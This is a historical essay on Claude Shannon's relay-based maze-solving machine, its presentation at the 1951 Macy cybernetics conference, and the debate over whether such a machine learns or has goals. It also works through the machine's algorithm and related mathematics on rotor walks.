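# Shannon's maze-solving mouse and the early arguments over whether machines learn and pursue goals

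## Rats in mazes, telephone relays and the Macy conferences

Around 1950 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, built a machine that searched a small maze by trial and error until it reached a goal, then repeated the route without a mistake. In March 1951 he showed it in New York at one of the Macy conferences on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The closed meeting included psychologists, psychiatrists, physiologists, mathematicians and engineers. They described the machine as learning, forgetting and even being neurotic. Its memory was a bank of telephone switches, simple enough for anyone with patience to trace. People can agree on every detail of how the machine worked and still disagree about whether it learned anything or had a goal.

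Sugimoto (杉本, 2010), in *クロード・シャノンの迷路探索機* ("Claude Shannon's maze-searching machine"), establishes that Shannon built two maze solvers. He brought the earlier one, the finger machine, to the 1951 meeting. Its motors moved a metal sensing finger through the maze. He later rebuilt it as the mouse machine, in which a magnet under the floor moved a wooden mouse, and the press made this version famous in 1952. Shannon called the maze solver Theseus, after the Greek hero who escaped from the labyrinth, and the press used the name for the mouse. As Sugimoto points out, the magazines of the time do not clearly distinguish the two machines, and the only paper Shannon published on his maze solvers is about the finger machine.

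### Shannon and the relay

Shannon was thirty-four at the time of the meeting. An author's note in his *Computers and Automata* (1953) traces his reputation to a paper that applied Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, to relay circuits and became a foundation of computer design. It also describes him as an authority on information theory, the mathematics of measuring and transmitting messages.

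A relay is an electrically operated switch that stays in one of two positions and so can store one binary digit. Current in a coil of wire turns the coil into a magnet, which pulls a small iron arm that opens or closes contacts in another circuit. When a telephone caller of the period lifted the receiver, current flowed down the line and through a relay's coil at the exchange, and the relay closed a contact that set other equipment searching for a free path for the call. Another relay stayed closed throughout the call to record that the line was engaged. One of its contacts fed current back to its own coil, which kept it closed after the initial pulse ended, until the caller hung up and broke the circuit. If somebody else dialed the number in the meantime, the equipment detected the closed contact and returned the busy tone.

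Relay circuits correspond directly to logical algebra. Two contacts one after the other pass current only if both are closed, which is the logical "and"; two contacts side by side pass it if either is closed, which is "or". Relays can also store information: one relay can hold either of two states, two relays can hold any of four, and *n* relays can hold any of 2ⁿ. Shannon's machine had two relays for each square of the maze, to store which of the four possible directions the finger took when it last left that square.

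### Who was in the room

The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, whose interests were mainly medical, paid for ten conferences between 1946 and 1953. Heims's *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), a history focused on the social scientists who took part, places them in the years when the public was just learning of wartime advances such as the general-purpose computer. Warren McCulloch, who had trained as a psychiatrist and worked on the physiology of the brain, chaired the meetings. His *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences* recalls that they began chiefly because the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his friends had applied feedback to every problem of regulation and goal-directed activity "from steam engines to human societies". In feedback, the result of an action returns to the system and affects what it does next.

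McCulloch mixed the disciplines deliberately. According to Pias (2004), in *Cybernetics*, a volume of essays and documents on the conferences, he counted members by field (three mathematicians, three physiologists, three psychiatrists and so on) and accepted recommendations only if they kept the balance. He turned away outsiders who asked to attend.

The eighth conference met on 15 and 16 March 1951 at the Beekman Hotel on Park Avenue. Shannon was one of six guests, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*. The others were Donald MacKay, a British physicist working on information theory; Herbert Birch, who studied animal communication; the literary critic I. A. Richards; the psychiatrist David Rioch; and John Bowman. Shannon had attended once before, in 1950, when he spoke on the redundancy of printed English.

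It is harder to establish which regular members came, and the American Society for Cybernetics warns that its roster is not definitive for any single meeting. The members most likely to have attended are those listed with a role in the 1951 proceedings by the Society or the printed programme. Besides McCulloch, these include the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie, the social psychologist Alex Bavelas, the statistician Leonard Savage, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the engineer Julian Bigelow, and Walter Pitts, McCulloch's mathematical collaborator. Heinz von Foerster, whom the Society lists under electrical engineering, edited the proceedings with the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. Wiener, whose name people attach to the whole enterprise, had dropped out, as had the mathematician John von Neumann. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson missed this meeting.

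Bateson, who was absent, had raised the subject five years earlier at the first conference, where he distinguished learning from learning to learn and asked whether a computer could do either. According to the Society's chronicle, learning in systems nonetheless remained a rare topic at the conferences. The chronicle's entry for March 1951 lists Shannon as a guest but doesn't mention his machine. The contents of *Cybernetics* (2016), the collected transactions, do list "Presentation of a Maze-Solving Machine", between Birch's paper on communication between animals and MacKay's on basic symbols.

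These transactions were edited before publication. Stenographers took down the early meetings, and from 1949 John Stroud, one of the guests, pressed the editors to use tape recorders. McCulloch told a correspondent that every speaker could go over his remarks before publication and "delete the more objectionable phrases". Pias reports that von Foerster thought the editors had to arrange, smooth and condense the talk, but wanted to keep first names and some of the jokes because they helped the discussion along. If a joke about a machine appears in the printed text, both the speaker and an editor left it in. Such jokes are therefore decent evidence of how these people were willing to appear in print, but weaker evidence of how the conversation sounded.

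### Why they watched the same demonstration

The conferences had paired talks on machines with talks on organisms from the start. At the first one, von Neumann described digital computers, and the neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó described their biological counterpart. Wiener then described goal-seeking machines, and Rosenblueth covered their biological counterparts.

These pairings rested on a specific theory. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) argued that because nervous activity is "all-or-none" (a nerve cell either fires or does not), events in a network of nerve cells can be treated as true or false propositions. They claimed that for any logical expression meeting certain conditions, one can find a network that behaves as the expression describes. Shannon had similarly described relay circuits in Boolean algebra. Someone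 who accepted both results could regard a panel of relays that found its way through a maze as a possible model, on a small scale, of nervous tissue.

The neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard objected at the first Macy conference, and again in 1950, that the brain works more by continuous quantities than by on-off signals. If he was right, a relay machine could match an animal's behaviour and still reveal little about how the animal produces it.

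The psychiatrist Kubie had emphasized compulsive repetition when he presented neurosis to the first conference. A psychiatrist with his views could see a symptom in a machine stuck in a loop, where an engineer would look for a fault in the circuit. Von Foerster thought that the group had developed no common jargon even after six years. In a draft preface to the 1951 volume, he wrote that it shared "an experiment with a set of conceptual models", and he believed that the models themselves served as a means of communication. A machine on a table suited that purpose well because everybody could point at it.

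### Why a maze

Psychologists were already familiar with mazes. Willard Small, at Clark University, had put rats into a scaled-down version of the Hampton Court hedge maze at the turn of the century, and by 1951 two generations of experimenters had followed him. A hungry rat starts at one end and finds food at the other, while the experimenter times the run and counts errors, usually entries into blind alleys. Both figures fall over repeated trials. Plotted against the number of trials, they give a learning curve, which the experimenter can use to compare animals, or the effects of diets, drugs and brain injuries, from behavior alone.

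Shannon's machine produced the same kind of record as a rat in a maze, wandering on the first run and not on the next, so it passed the usual test of learning. But a drop in errors shows only that something from the earlier run persisted and affected the later one, not what that something was. American psychologists had already argued for years about what persisted in the rat.

### Habits or a map: Hull and Tolman

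Clark Hull, at Yale, held that a rat in a maze acquires habits, which are responses tied to a place or a cue, such as turning left at a particular corner. Food strengthens the responses that come before it. In Hull's account, a rat that has mastered the maze has a chain of these responses, each bringing it to the cue for the next, and nothing in the chain represents the layout of the maze.

Edward Tolman (1886–1959) thought that the rat learned the layout of the maze. *Cognitive Maps in Bemazed Rats, and Humans*, from Mapping as Process, describes him as a pioneer of behavioural psychology. He had taught at Berkeley since 1918 and was best known for his maze experiments. In his account, the rat builds up something like a map of where things are and can use it to take a new route, one it has never been rewarded for taking.

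Both theories predict that a rat will improve in an unchanged maze, so testing one against the other requires changing the maze. Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish did this in an experiment they published in 1946, which Tolman described again in "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" (1948). They trained rats to cross a circular table, enter an alley on the far side and follow it round several turns to a box of food, which lay ahead of the starting point and to the right. Then they blocked the alley and opened eighteen straight paths that fanned out from the table. According to Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013), a rat with only habits should choose one of the paths most like the old one, number 9 or 10, on either side of the blocked alley, while a rat with a map should choose a path like number 6, which pointed towards the food.

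The rats ran into the old alley, came back, tried the first few inches of various paths, and finally each chose one. Of more than fifty rats, 36 percent chose path 6. Random choice among the eighteen paths would have given each between 5 and 6 percent. The next most popular was path 1, with 17 percent, which led towards the side of the room where the food had been.

Nearly half of the rats took neither path 6 nor path 1, so Public Radio East overstates the result when it reports that they did exactly what the map view predicts. Still, the rats chose path 6 far more often than chance would predict, and if only similarity to the old response mattered, they should have favored the paths next to the old alley. One answer from Hull's side was that a lamp shone near the food, and a rat that has learned to approach a light does not need a map. Hull had also argued that an animal learns families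 of habits that lead to the same goal, so that when one fails, the next takes over. The lamp seems the more damaging point, because it offers a simple explanation of the choice that was supposed to require a map.

Readers can also easily make too much of the word "map". Philosophers and psychologists often present Tolman's 1948 paper as an early case of explaining behaviour by inner representations, a reading that *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) argues projects later psychology onto the paper and badly distorts it. The experimental method is the useful part of this dispute for judging a machine, and it works without any settled view of what a map in the head would be. An experimenter can block the old route or move the starting point, and see whether what the machine has stored helps it on a journey it has not made before.

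### Three questions

Three different questions hide in a sentence such as "the machine learned the maze".

Two people who disagree about what the machine does can check its wiring and a record of its runs, from which they can work out the position of each relay after each move.

Whether Shannon's mouse learns or has a goal depends on what those words require as well as on its wiring. The relay that marks a telephone line as engaged shows the difficulty. An event changes the relay's state, and the change lasts and alters how the exchange treats the next call. If learning is any lasting effect of past events on later behaviour, the exchange learns that the line is busy, which few people would say. If learning requires a map of the kind Tolman claimed for his rats, an animal that only ever acquired the kind of habits Hull described would not count as learning, which seems just as odd. A usable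 definition has to fall somewhere between these two, and people can understand the circuit correctly and still disagree about where.

Participants at the conference had a similar argument about animals. Birch wanted to separate mere behaviour from "true communication", which he thought involved anticipation, intention and learning. Rosenblueth and Bigelow, who with Wiener had proposed in 1943 to define purpose through feedback, replied that his terms were ambiguous and mentalistic, an objection that did not require disputing what his animals had done.

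Why observers describe a machine in psychological terms is a question about people, and it can be studied without deciding whether they are right. An audience that calls a machine neurotic may be stating a theory, borrowing a handy term or making a joke, so its choice of words is poor evidence about the relays. The engaged-line relay and the relays in the maze solver are the same sort of component, and both hold a trace of what happened earlier, so the difference in how people describe them needs explaining. The telephone exchange works out of sight, whereas the audience could watch the maze solver's finger run into walls and then stop running into them. Several of those watching were psychologists, and their profession had for fifty years described the same change in rats as learning.

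## How the machine solved a maze and remembered the way

In March 1951, Shannon showed the finger machine, which had no mouse and searched a five-by-five grid with wires for walls. His typescript describing it, *Theseus—A Maze-Solving Machine*, survives among his papers in the Library of Congress. The machine's whereabouts are unknown, so Sugimoto reconstructs it from the typescript and the printed record of the talk.

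### Wires, motors and relays

Shannon could stretch a wire along any border between two squares, as long as every square kept at least one open side. One motor drove a carriage east and west. A second motor moved the finger north and south with a long screw that reached from the carriage across the maze. When the finger touched a wire, it closed an electric circuit, and the motors moved the finger back to the centre of the square and then off in another direction. Each square had a socket at its centre, and Shannon marked the goal by pinning a round piece of metal into one of them. When the finger touched the metal, a lamp lit, a bell rang and the motors stopped.

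About 75 relays controlled the finger. Fifty of them formed the direction memory, in which a pair of relays for each square stored the finger's last exit from it. The other 25 or so tracked the finger's current state, such as the side from which it had entered its square and the direction in which it was moving.

Each square's pair of switches had only four states, one for each compass direction, so none was left to mark the square as unvisited. A square that the finger had never entered still stored a direction, left over from an earlier maze or from however the switches happened to be set.

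### The exploration strategy and the goal strategy

Shannon wired in two rules for moving the finger. The exploration strategy searches a new maze. When the finger arrives in a square, the rule runs as follows:

1. Read the direction stored for this square and turn 90 degrees counterclockwise from it.
2. If that is the direction from which the finger has just come, skip it and turn another 90 degrees.
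3. Move that way. On hitting a wall, return to the centre, turn another 90 degrees and try again.
4. If a full rotation finds no way out, start a second rotation, in which the direction of entry is allowed.
5. On leaving, store the direction taken.

In Sugimoto's example, the finger left a square by the east side on its last visit and now enters from the south. It tries north and then west, skips south, and tries east. If a wall blocks the east too, perhaps because someone has moved a wire since the last visit, the finger tries north and west again and then leaves by the south.

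Shannon added the skip in the second step while he was developing the machine. Without it, the finger kept returning to the square it had just left and repeating its search, and solving the maze took about three times as long.

In a single winding corridor through all 25 squares, with the start at one end and the goal at the other, the skip can save hundreds of moves if every memory happens to point towards the goal. Without the skip, the finger enters a new square, turns away from the stored forward direction, finds that the only other opening is behind it, and goes back. It retreats all the way to the start before it can get one square further. If it has come *k* squares along the corridor, reaching the next square takes *k* moves back and *k* + 1 moves forward. The finger therefore first reaches the square *k* places along after *k*² moves, and the goal, 24 places along, after 576. With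 the skip, the finger cannot turn round in a corridor, so it reaches the goal in 24 moves.

Real mazes had junctions, and a first solution usually took between 100 and 200 moves, an average of four to eight visits to each square. Shannon gave a figure of under 1,000 moves for the hardest maze, the worst starting square and the least favorable memory settings.

When the finger touches the goal, a relay switches the machine to the goal strategy. In each square the finger now tries the stored direction first. If a wall is in the way, the finger turns counterclockwise from that direction until it finds an opening.

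The two rules differ mainly in which direction they try first. Exploration starts a quarter-turn past the last exit, so the finger leaves by a different side if it can, while the goal strategy starts with the last exit. Reaching the goal adds nothing to the direction memory. The same fifty relays, in the same positions, now guide the finger along a route because another circuit reads them differently.

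### A maze of six squares

A maze small enough to work through by hand shows both rules at work. The lines are open passages, and there are walls everywhere else:

```
a — b — c
|   |
d   e — f
```

The finger starts at d, the goal is at c, and all six memories begin at north. The turning order is north, west, south, east and then north again.

| Move | Square | Stored on arrival | What happens | Stored on leaving |
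|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | north | hits walls to the west, south and east; leaves north | north |
| 2 | a | north | hits a wall to the west; skips south; leaves east | east |
| 3 | b | north | skips west; leaves south | south |
| 4 | e | north | hits walls to the west and south; leaves east | east |
| 5 | f | north | skips west; hits walls to the south, east and north; leaves west on the second rotation | west |
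| 6 | e | east | leaves north | north |
| 7 | b | south | leaves east and reaches the goal | east |

On the first run, the finger follows the path d, a, b, e, f, e, b, c in seven moves, with nine collisions. Without the skip, it would have needed thirteen moves (d, a, d, a, b, a, d, a, b, e, f, e, b, c), because it would have gone back to d twice before getting past b.

For the second run, Shannon would put the finger back at d without resetting the relays. The remembered direction is north at d and east at both a and b, so the finger goes from d to a to b to c in three moves without hitting anything.

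The detour to e and f was dropped because the direction stored for square b changed. On move 3 the finger left b to the south, towards the dead end, and the memory stored south. On move 7 it left b again, this time to the east, and east replaced south. No circuit identified e and f as a dead end or worked out that the route could be shorter. The finger had to come back through b to reach the goal, so the last direction stored for b was the one that led there.

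The directions stored in the dead end are useful too. They are west at f and north at e, so a finger placed at f goes to e, then b, then c. Every square the finger has visited now has a stored direction that leads towards c, including squares that are not on the route from d.

### Why the stored directions lead to the goal

This works in every maze. To prove it, we number the moves of the search 1, 2, 3 and so on until the finger reaches the goal. For any square *x* visited on the way, let *n* be the move on which the finger last left *x*. That move took it into a neighbouring square *y*, and the memory at *x* now points to *y*. If *y* is not the goal, the finger must have left *y* later, so its last exit from *y* came after move *n*.

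The finger therefore last left each square on the stored path later than it last left the square before. In the six-square maze, the path from d runs through d, a and b, which the finger last left on moves 1, 2 and 7. On the path from f, the last exits were on moves 5, 6 and 7. Because these times always increase, the path cannot return to a square it has already passed through. The maze has finitely many squares, so the path must end, and it can only end at the goal because every other square the finger visited has a stored exit.

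A route in a maze of 25 squares that never repeats a square has at most 24 moves. Shannon used this number in another part of the circuit.

The proof does not depend on the order in which the finger turns. If the machine had chosen each direction at random, its stored directions would still have led to the goal, as long as each new exit from a square replaced the one before. The turning order affects how soon the finger first reaches the goal. The second run is free of mistakes because the machine keeps only the last exit from each square.

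Sugimoto says that the memory of each square holds the direction of the shortest way to the goal, which claims too much. It is true of a maze like the one above, where only one path between any two squares avoids repetition. It can fail as soon as the passages form a closed loop:

```
B — A — H
|   |   |
C — D — G
```

If the finger starts at A, with the goal at G and all the memories set to north again, it tries west first and finds the way open. It reaches G in four moves, through B, C and D, and will take the same route every time it starts from A. Going from A directly to D or H, and then to G, would have taken two moves.

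### The loop and the step counter

The machine could get stuck in the same maze. Suppose the finger has learned the route A, B, C, D, G, and someone then puts a wall between D and G. The finger starts from A under the goal strategy and moves as before until it reaches D, where it tries east and hits the new wall. It turns counterclockwise to north, which is open, and goes back to A. The stored direction at D is now north, so the four stored directions form a loop, and the finger keeps circling through A, B, C and D without hitting anything.

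The way to the goal through H is still open, but under the goal strategy the finger tries another direction only when it hits a wall, and the stored direction at A takes it west to B every time. The proof about last exits doesn't rule out this loop, because it applies to a search that ended at the goal in a maze that nobody altered afterward. Shannon set up a loop of this kind for his audience in New York, which prompted the remark about neurosis.

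He had also built in a step counter, which the typescript calls the discouragement circuit, to get the machine out of the goal strategy. It counts the squares that the finger passes through under that strategy. When the count reaches 23, the machine returns to exploration on the next move, the 24th.

In the example, the finger completes six laps in 24 moves and returns to A from D. The stored direction at A is west. Exploration turns the finger to the south, skips that direction because it leads back to D, and sends the finger east to H. The stored direction at H is still north. The finger skips west, goes south and rings the bell at G, having found the other route in two moves.

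The counter works without detecting loops. A learned route never has more than 24 moves, so a finger that has made 24 moves without reaching the goal cannot be following one. Either somebody has changed the maze or the finger began in a part that the search never reached. A finger whose learned route had three moves still goes round for 24 moves before anything changes, because the machine keeps no record of the successful route's length.

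Shannon described the machine as able to forget a solution that no longer applied. When the counter switches the machine back to exploration, every relay in the direction memory stays as it was, and each square keeps its old direction until the finger next leaves it. If the new search reaches the goal quickly, many squares keep directions from the earlier maze, and some of those may still be right.

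### No goal, and no way back

If Shannon left out the metal goal piece, the search never ended, because the step counter acts only on the goal strategy and exploration has no limit of its own. In the six-square maze without a goal, the finger goes d, a, b, e, f, e, b, c, b, a and back to d, using each of the five passages once in each direction. The machine has no relay to record that it has searched every square, so it repeats these ten moves indefinitely.

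The machine could not run a learned route backwards either, because each square stores only one way out and no relay records where the run began. In the six-square maze, a finger at c can only move west to b. The memories at a and e both point to b, so even a circuit that could read the neighbouring squares could not determine which of them came earlier on the route. To get the finger back to d, Shannon would have had to put the goal there and let the machine search again.

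The typescript includes Shannon's list of features that Bell Laboratories might patent, which Sugimoto reproduces. One item is a machine that can solve a maze and go back over its path. If that refers to the finger machine, it presumably means repeating the path in the same direction, because the stored directions allowed nothing else.

### From finger to mouse

The typescript already mentions the idea of replacing the finger with a mouse moved by magnetism. Sugimoto thinks that Shannon kept the main circuits when he rebuilt the machine, and mainly changed how it sensed walls and how it looked. No circuit diagram of the mouse machine survives in Shannon's papers or at the MIT Museum, which has the machine. The claim that both versions followed the same rules therefore rests on their behaviour and their similar numbers of relays.

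The carriage now ran beneath a metal floor and held an electromagnet in place of the finger. The wooden mouse had a bar magnet inside it, so it moved and turned with the electromagnet. Aluminium plates replaced the wires. When the mouse's copper whiskers touched a plate, current flowed through them to the floor, which signalled a wall to the relays. Switches under the floor responded to the mouse's magnet, so Shannon could pick the mouse up and put it down elsewhere, and the electromagnet would locate it.

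A July 1952 description in the journal *Electrical Engineering*, reprinted on the website Cyberneticzoo's page *1952*, lists fifty relays in the mouse's memory, the same number as in the finger machine, and forty more in the "programming circuit". That is consistent with the figure of nearly 100 that Sugimoto takes from a Bell company magazine. The mouse took a minute or two to find the goal the first time and 12 to 15 seconds after that. Sugimoto gives the same 12 to 15 seconds for the finger machine, but cites a July 1952 *Life* article about the mouse.

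According to the journal, the mouse could solve "more than a million million different mazes". The floor had forty slots for walls, one for each border between neighbouring squares. Each slot could be filled or empty, which gives 2⁴⁰ arrangements, or about 1.1 million million. If the journal's number came from this calculation, it includes many arrangements in which walls cut the mouse off from the goal.

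Later accounts often confuse the two machines. MIT News dates the magnetic mouse to 1950. Cyberneticzoo separates an earlier model from the one of 1952, but its page on the earlier model, *1950*, calls that a mouse too. It also gives the title of Shannon's 1951 paper as "Presentation of a Maze-Solving Mouse", though the printed title has "Machine" instead of "Mouse". On the same page, Cyberneticzoo says it cannot confirm how many maze solvers Shannon and Bell Laboratories built.

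Sources disagree more seriously about what the relays stored. MIT Technology Review's *Mighty mouse*, an article about a film that Bell Laboratories made in 1952, says that when the whiskers touched a wall, a relay recorded that the square had a wall on that side, and the mouse then turned 90 degrees clockwise. If the relays recorded walls, the memory would have been something like a plan of the maze, and the machine would have needed further circuits to work out a route from it. The number of relays counts against this. A record of walls needs one relay for each of the forty slots, or a hundred if every square keeps its own record of four sides. Storing one direction for each of the 25 squares takes fifty relays, two per square. The direction of turning is harder to settle, since Shannon could have reversed it when he rebuilt the machine, but it doesn't affect the argument about last exits.

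The rules in the typescript involve no randomness, though the article also quotes an executive at AT&T, the owner of Bell Laboratories, who calls the mouse's method "random trial and error". If Shannon had put the finger in the same square of the same maze with the same memory settings, it would have repeated every move, including the collisions.

In May 1952 Time's *Science* column reported that when the mouse started in an unexplored part of the maze, it used trial and error until it reached a familiar part, then dashed for the cheese "with confident precision". Under the finger machine's rules, the relays follow the same procedure in both parts. In each square they send the mouse in the stored direction, or in the next open one if there is a wall. In unexplored squares the stored directions are leftovers, so the mouse bumps about, while in explored squares they lead to the goal. To a spectator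 the change looks like recognition, but it comes from the different contents of the memory, and no circuit registers that the mouse has entered a familiar part.

The rules also imply an exception to what Time reported. Leftover directions can form a loop, and the step counter then returns the machine to exploration. A mouse that enters familiar squares while exploring does not follow the stored directions, because exploration begins by turning away from them.

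### Does the search always reach the goal?

At the end of the 1952 film, Shannon tells viewers that the mouse's method will "solve any possible maze". He must have meant mazes that have a path to the goal, so the claim to test is that exploration will eventually reach the goal in any finite maze of this kind.

Mathematicians and physicists have since studied a rule very close to his. In 1996, *Eulerian Walkers as a model of Self-Organised Criticality*, by Priezzhev, Dhar and colleagues, described a walker on a network with an arrow at every junction. When the walker reaches a junction, it turns the arrow to the next exit in a fixed order and leaves that way. This is Shannon's exploration strategy without the skip. Walls make no difference, because a blocked direction drops out of the rotation. The physicists suggested reading their rule as "an intention of the walker to maximize intervals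 between successive visits" to the same link.

*Eulerian walkers on $\mathbb{Z}^2$ have range exponent 2/3* (Bou-Rabee and Peres, 2026) traces the rule to two independent 1996 sources, this physics paper and Wagner, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein's computer science paper on exploration. But Shannon added the skip only partway through development, so if the rest of the rule was already in place, his relays were following the plain version by 1951 at the latest.

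Priezzhev and colleagues proved that on any finite network the plain rule ends in a repeating tour that uses every passage exactly once in each direction. Their argument follows the walker through one round, which starts when it leaves along some passage and ends when it takes that passage in the same direction again. Suppose another passage, leading out of some junction, were the first to repeat. Because the exits rotate, the walker must have left that junction once by every exit and then once more. It must also have arrived that many times, which is more than the number of passages leading in, so one of those had already repeated, contrary to the assumption. Each round therefore uses a passage at most once in each direction. If a round leaves some exits of a visited junction unused, the arrow there has not gone full circle, so the next round cannot be the same. The rounds get longer until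 they include every passage.

A walker that uses every passage also visits every square, so under the plain rule Shannon's claim is correct. Yanovski, Wagner and Bruckstein (2003) showed in *A Distributed Ant Algorithm for Efficiently Patrolling a Network* that a single walker settles into its tour within 2|E|D moves, where |E| is the number of passages and D is the greatest distance between any two squares, measured along the shortest path. A maze of 25 squares without closed loops has 24 passages, and D is at most 24, so the walker settles within 1,152 moves. One more tour takes another 48, for a total of 1,200. In *The range of a rotor walk*, Florescu, Levine and Peres (2014) proved a bound on the time a walker needs to use every passage in both directions, which for this maze is also 1,200 moves.

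The proof by Priezzhev and colleagues depends on the walker taking every exit in turn. Shannon's machine had the skip, but this does not matter in a maze without closed loops. In such a maze, a finger that leaves a square can return only through the same opening. When it returns, the stored direction and the direction of entry are the same, and exploration begins a quarter-turn past both. With or without the skip, the finger finds any other opening before it reaches the one behind it. The skip can therefore change the finger's path only on its first visit to a square, where it has the same effect as a different initial direction in the memory. The results for the plain rule, including the limits on the number of moves, hold for any initial directions, so they also apply to Shannon's machine in these mazes. His figure of under 1,000 moves at worst is a little below the mathematical limit of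 1,200.

The skip changes the finger's path in a closed loop. In a ring of four squares, each open only to its two neighbours, the plain rule eventually takes the finger through all four passages in both directions, which takes eight moves. With the skip, the finger goes round the ring in one direction for ever, four moves to a lap, and never settles into the tour that the physicists described.

It still visits all four squares, and a different argument shows that the same is true in any finite maze. *Rotor-routing on Galton-Watson trees*, a 2014 paper, uses the fact that if a walker following the plain rule visits a junction infinitely often, it also visits the neighbouring junctions infinitely often. This remains true when the finger skips the direction it came from. If a search never ends, the finger visits some square *x* infinitely often, because the maze is finite. Suppose that *x*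 has an open neighbour *y* that the finger stops visiting after a certain time. From then on, the finger never enters *x* from *y*, so it never skips the direction of *y*. Each time it leaves *x*, the stored direction advances by at least a quarter-turn, and it cannot pass the direction of *y* without the finger going there, because that way is open. The finger must therefore enter *y* by the fourth departure at the latest, which contradicts the assumption.

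So the finger visits every neighbour of *x* infinitely often, and likewise every neighbour of those, and so on through the whole connected maze. That includes the goal, where the search would have stopped on the first visit. Exploration must therefore reach the goal, and Shannon's claim holds for the machine as he built it. The argument gives no useful limit on the number of moves, though, so Shannon's own statement is the only support for the worst case of under 1,000 moves in mazes with closed loops.

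The maze has to be finite. Florescu and colleagues proved that on an endless network, a walker following the plain rule wanders off for good, visiting each place only a finite number of times, if the initial arrows include an infinite path pointing towards the start. On an endless square grid with random initial arrows, Bou-Rabee and Peres proved that the walker visits every square infinitely often. However, the radius of the explored region grows only as the cube root of the number of steps, and the walker reaches new squares more slowly than it would if it chose each step at random.

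Shannon promised that the method would work on any possible maze, but he ended the film by walling the mouse into a single square, a maze that no rule could solve.

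## What the participants said at the March 1951 meeting

The Macy Foundation published the transactions of the eighth conference in 1952, and the session on Shannon's machine fills pages 173 to 180. Shannon runs and explains the finger machine, and the audience interrupts. The speakers include McCulloch, Pitts, Savage, Bigelow, Gerard, Teuber, Mead, von Foerster, the psychiatrist Henry Brosin and the social scientist Lawrence Frank.

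Nobody in the printed session argues outright that the machine does or doesn't learn. Shannon comes closest in his introduction, where he suggests that it may interest the group because of its connection with trial-and-error learning, forgetting and feedback. The others use words like "relearn" and "conditioned" while asking about something else. They express their doubts by asking what the machine lacks.

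### How the talk became print

Janet Freed, the assistant to the conference programme, did much of the work of turning speech into text. Hayles (1999), in *Contesting for the Body of Information*, a chapter of *How We Became Posthuman*, reconstructs her role from letters and the minutes of editors' meetings. In January 1947 Freed sent McCulloch a typescript of the second conference and apologized for its "many, many blank spaces". Frank Fremont-Smith, who organized the conferences for the Foundation, had told her and her staff to play each recording only twice and type what they heard. Later she pressed for speakers to hand in drafts before they spoke, and either learned to use a stenotype machine or hired somebody who could.

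Freed's letter shows that recordings of some kind existed by 1947, two years before Stroud began urging the editors to use tape recorders. Neither fact establishes how Shannon's 1951 session was recorded.

Speakers could cut their own remarks before publication. All three editors (von Foerster, Mead and Teuber) had asked Shannon questions, so they were editing their own words as well as other people's. Teuber took the job so seriously that he tried to resign as editor after the tenth conference, because he could not get that transcript "into any sort of shape". The Foundation printed formal papers from that meeting instead. Careful editing may partly explain the quick exchanges in the 1951 volume.

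Mead warned the group in 1952 that language also includes posture, gesture and intonation, none of which appear in the printed text. In the session's most famous remark, Gerard said of the looping machine, "A neurosis", and Shannon replied, "Yes". Gerard might have been joking, offering a diagnosis or both. The editing also weakens any argument from silence, because someone could have objected that a bank of relays cannot learn anything and later struck the objection out.

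*Running Amok in Labyrinthine Systems*, an essay in *Limn* by the historian of science Rebecca Lemov, describes the machine as first electrifying and then unnerving its audience. The printed session contains questions, explanations and a few quips, which are not enough to show what the audience felt.

### Questions about the mechanism

Much of the discussion was ordinary engineering talk. Pitts asked whether the machine followed a fixed strategy or a random one. Shannon replied that it had no random element. He said he had considered one, but a fixed strategy was easier to build.

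Savage asked more of these questions than most. Shannon had told the audience that the relays forgot everything when he switched the machine off. Savage asked whether this meant they returned to a neutral position, and Shannon said that their positions were meaningless rather than neutral. The correction is useful because somebody who hears "forgot" will probably imagine an empty memory, and this memory was never empty. Savage also asked what happened when a wall blocked the machine's chosen move, which Shannon's turning rule covers.

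Von Foerster asked what the machine would do if there was no goal. Shannon said that it would work out a path through every square and repeat it, still looking. Frank called this "all too human," and Brosin remarked that George Orwell should have seen it. Lemov attaches the Orwell remark to the vicious circle that Shannon had shown earlier, but Brosin was responding to the search for a goal that isn't there. Frank's comment also makes more sense in that setting, since people do keep looking in the same places for lost keys.

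McCulloch asked whether the machine could still find its way with its motors reversed. The answer was that it could only if Shannon also reversed the switches that tracked the finger's position. Otherwise the machine would "think" it was moving one way and store that direction while it moved another. Gerard compared this to an operation that crosses an animal's motor nerves, so that the animal bends a limb when it should straighten it.

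### The loop

Shannon moved the walls to trap the finger in a loop of four squares. As the finger went round, he said that it had "established a vicious circle, or a singing condition". Gerard called this a "neurosis". Shannon agreed and said he had built in an antineurotic circuit, by which he meant the step counter.

Savage asked whether the machine could start circling only after it had been conditioned, and not while its mind was blank. Shannon agreed, which is nearly right. The finger can circle under the goal strategy only if the machine has already found a goal, but the directions in the circle need not come from that successful search. They may be left over in squares the finger has not visited since Shannon switched the machine on.

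Mead asked whether the machine stopped after going round a number of times. Shannon said it did, after about six, when the counter cut in.

Hayles traces the engineers' slang "singing" to feedback that makes an audio amplifier oscillate, which the operator hears as a whistle in the headphones. She also reports that McCulloch and Pitts had used "singing condition" at an earlier conference for neuroses modelled as loops in networks of nerve cells. Kubie had published the underlying idea in 1930, when he was still a neurophysiologist, suggesting that neuroses might come from excitation that keeps travelling round a closed circuit of nerve cells. So whatever tone Gerard used, his word "neurosis" had a theory behind it, and people in the room could connect it with a circuit.

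By 1951 Kubie had become a psychoanalyst and moved on to a different theory. At the sixth conference he explained neurosis as the pursuit of an unconscious goal in symbolic form. For example, a man who wants security may pursue money because it stands for security, then feel no safer when he gets it. Shannon's machine fits this theory badly. Its finger was following directions that no longer led to the goal, rather than pursuing a substitute for it, which looks more like an outdated habit than a symptom.

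In the printed session, Shannon tells the audience about the counter and then points out that the machine has gone back to exploring. This contradicts Lemov, who writes that the machine could never have left the loop without outside input.

### What the machine could not do

After the counter sent the finger exploring again, Teuber asked whether the machine had to relearn the entire maze or could still use part of what it had stored. Shannon said that, as it stood, the machine could not use any of its earlier information. Savage doubted this because the machine seemed to him to be trying to use it.

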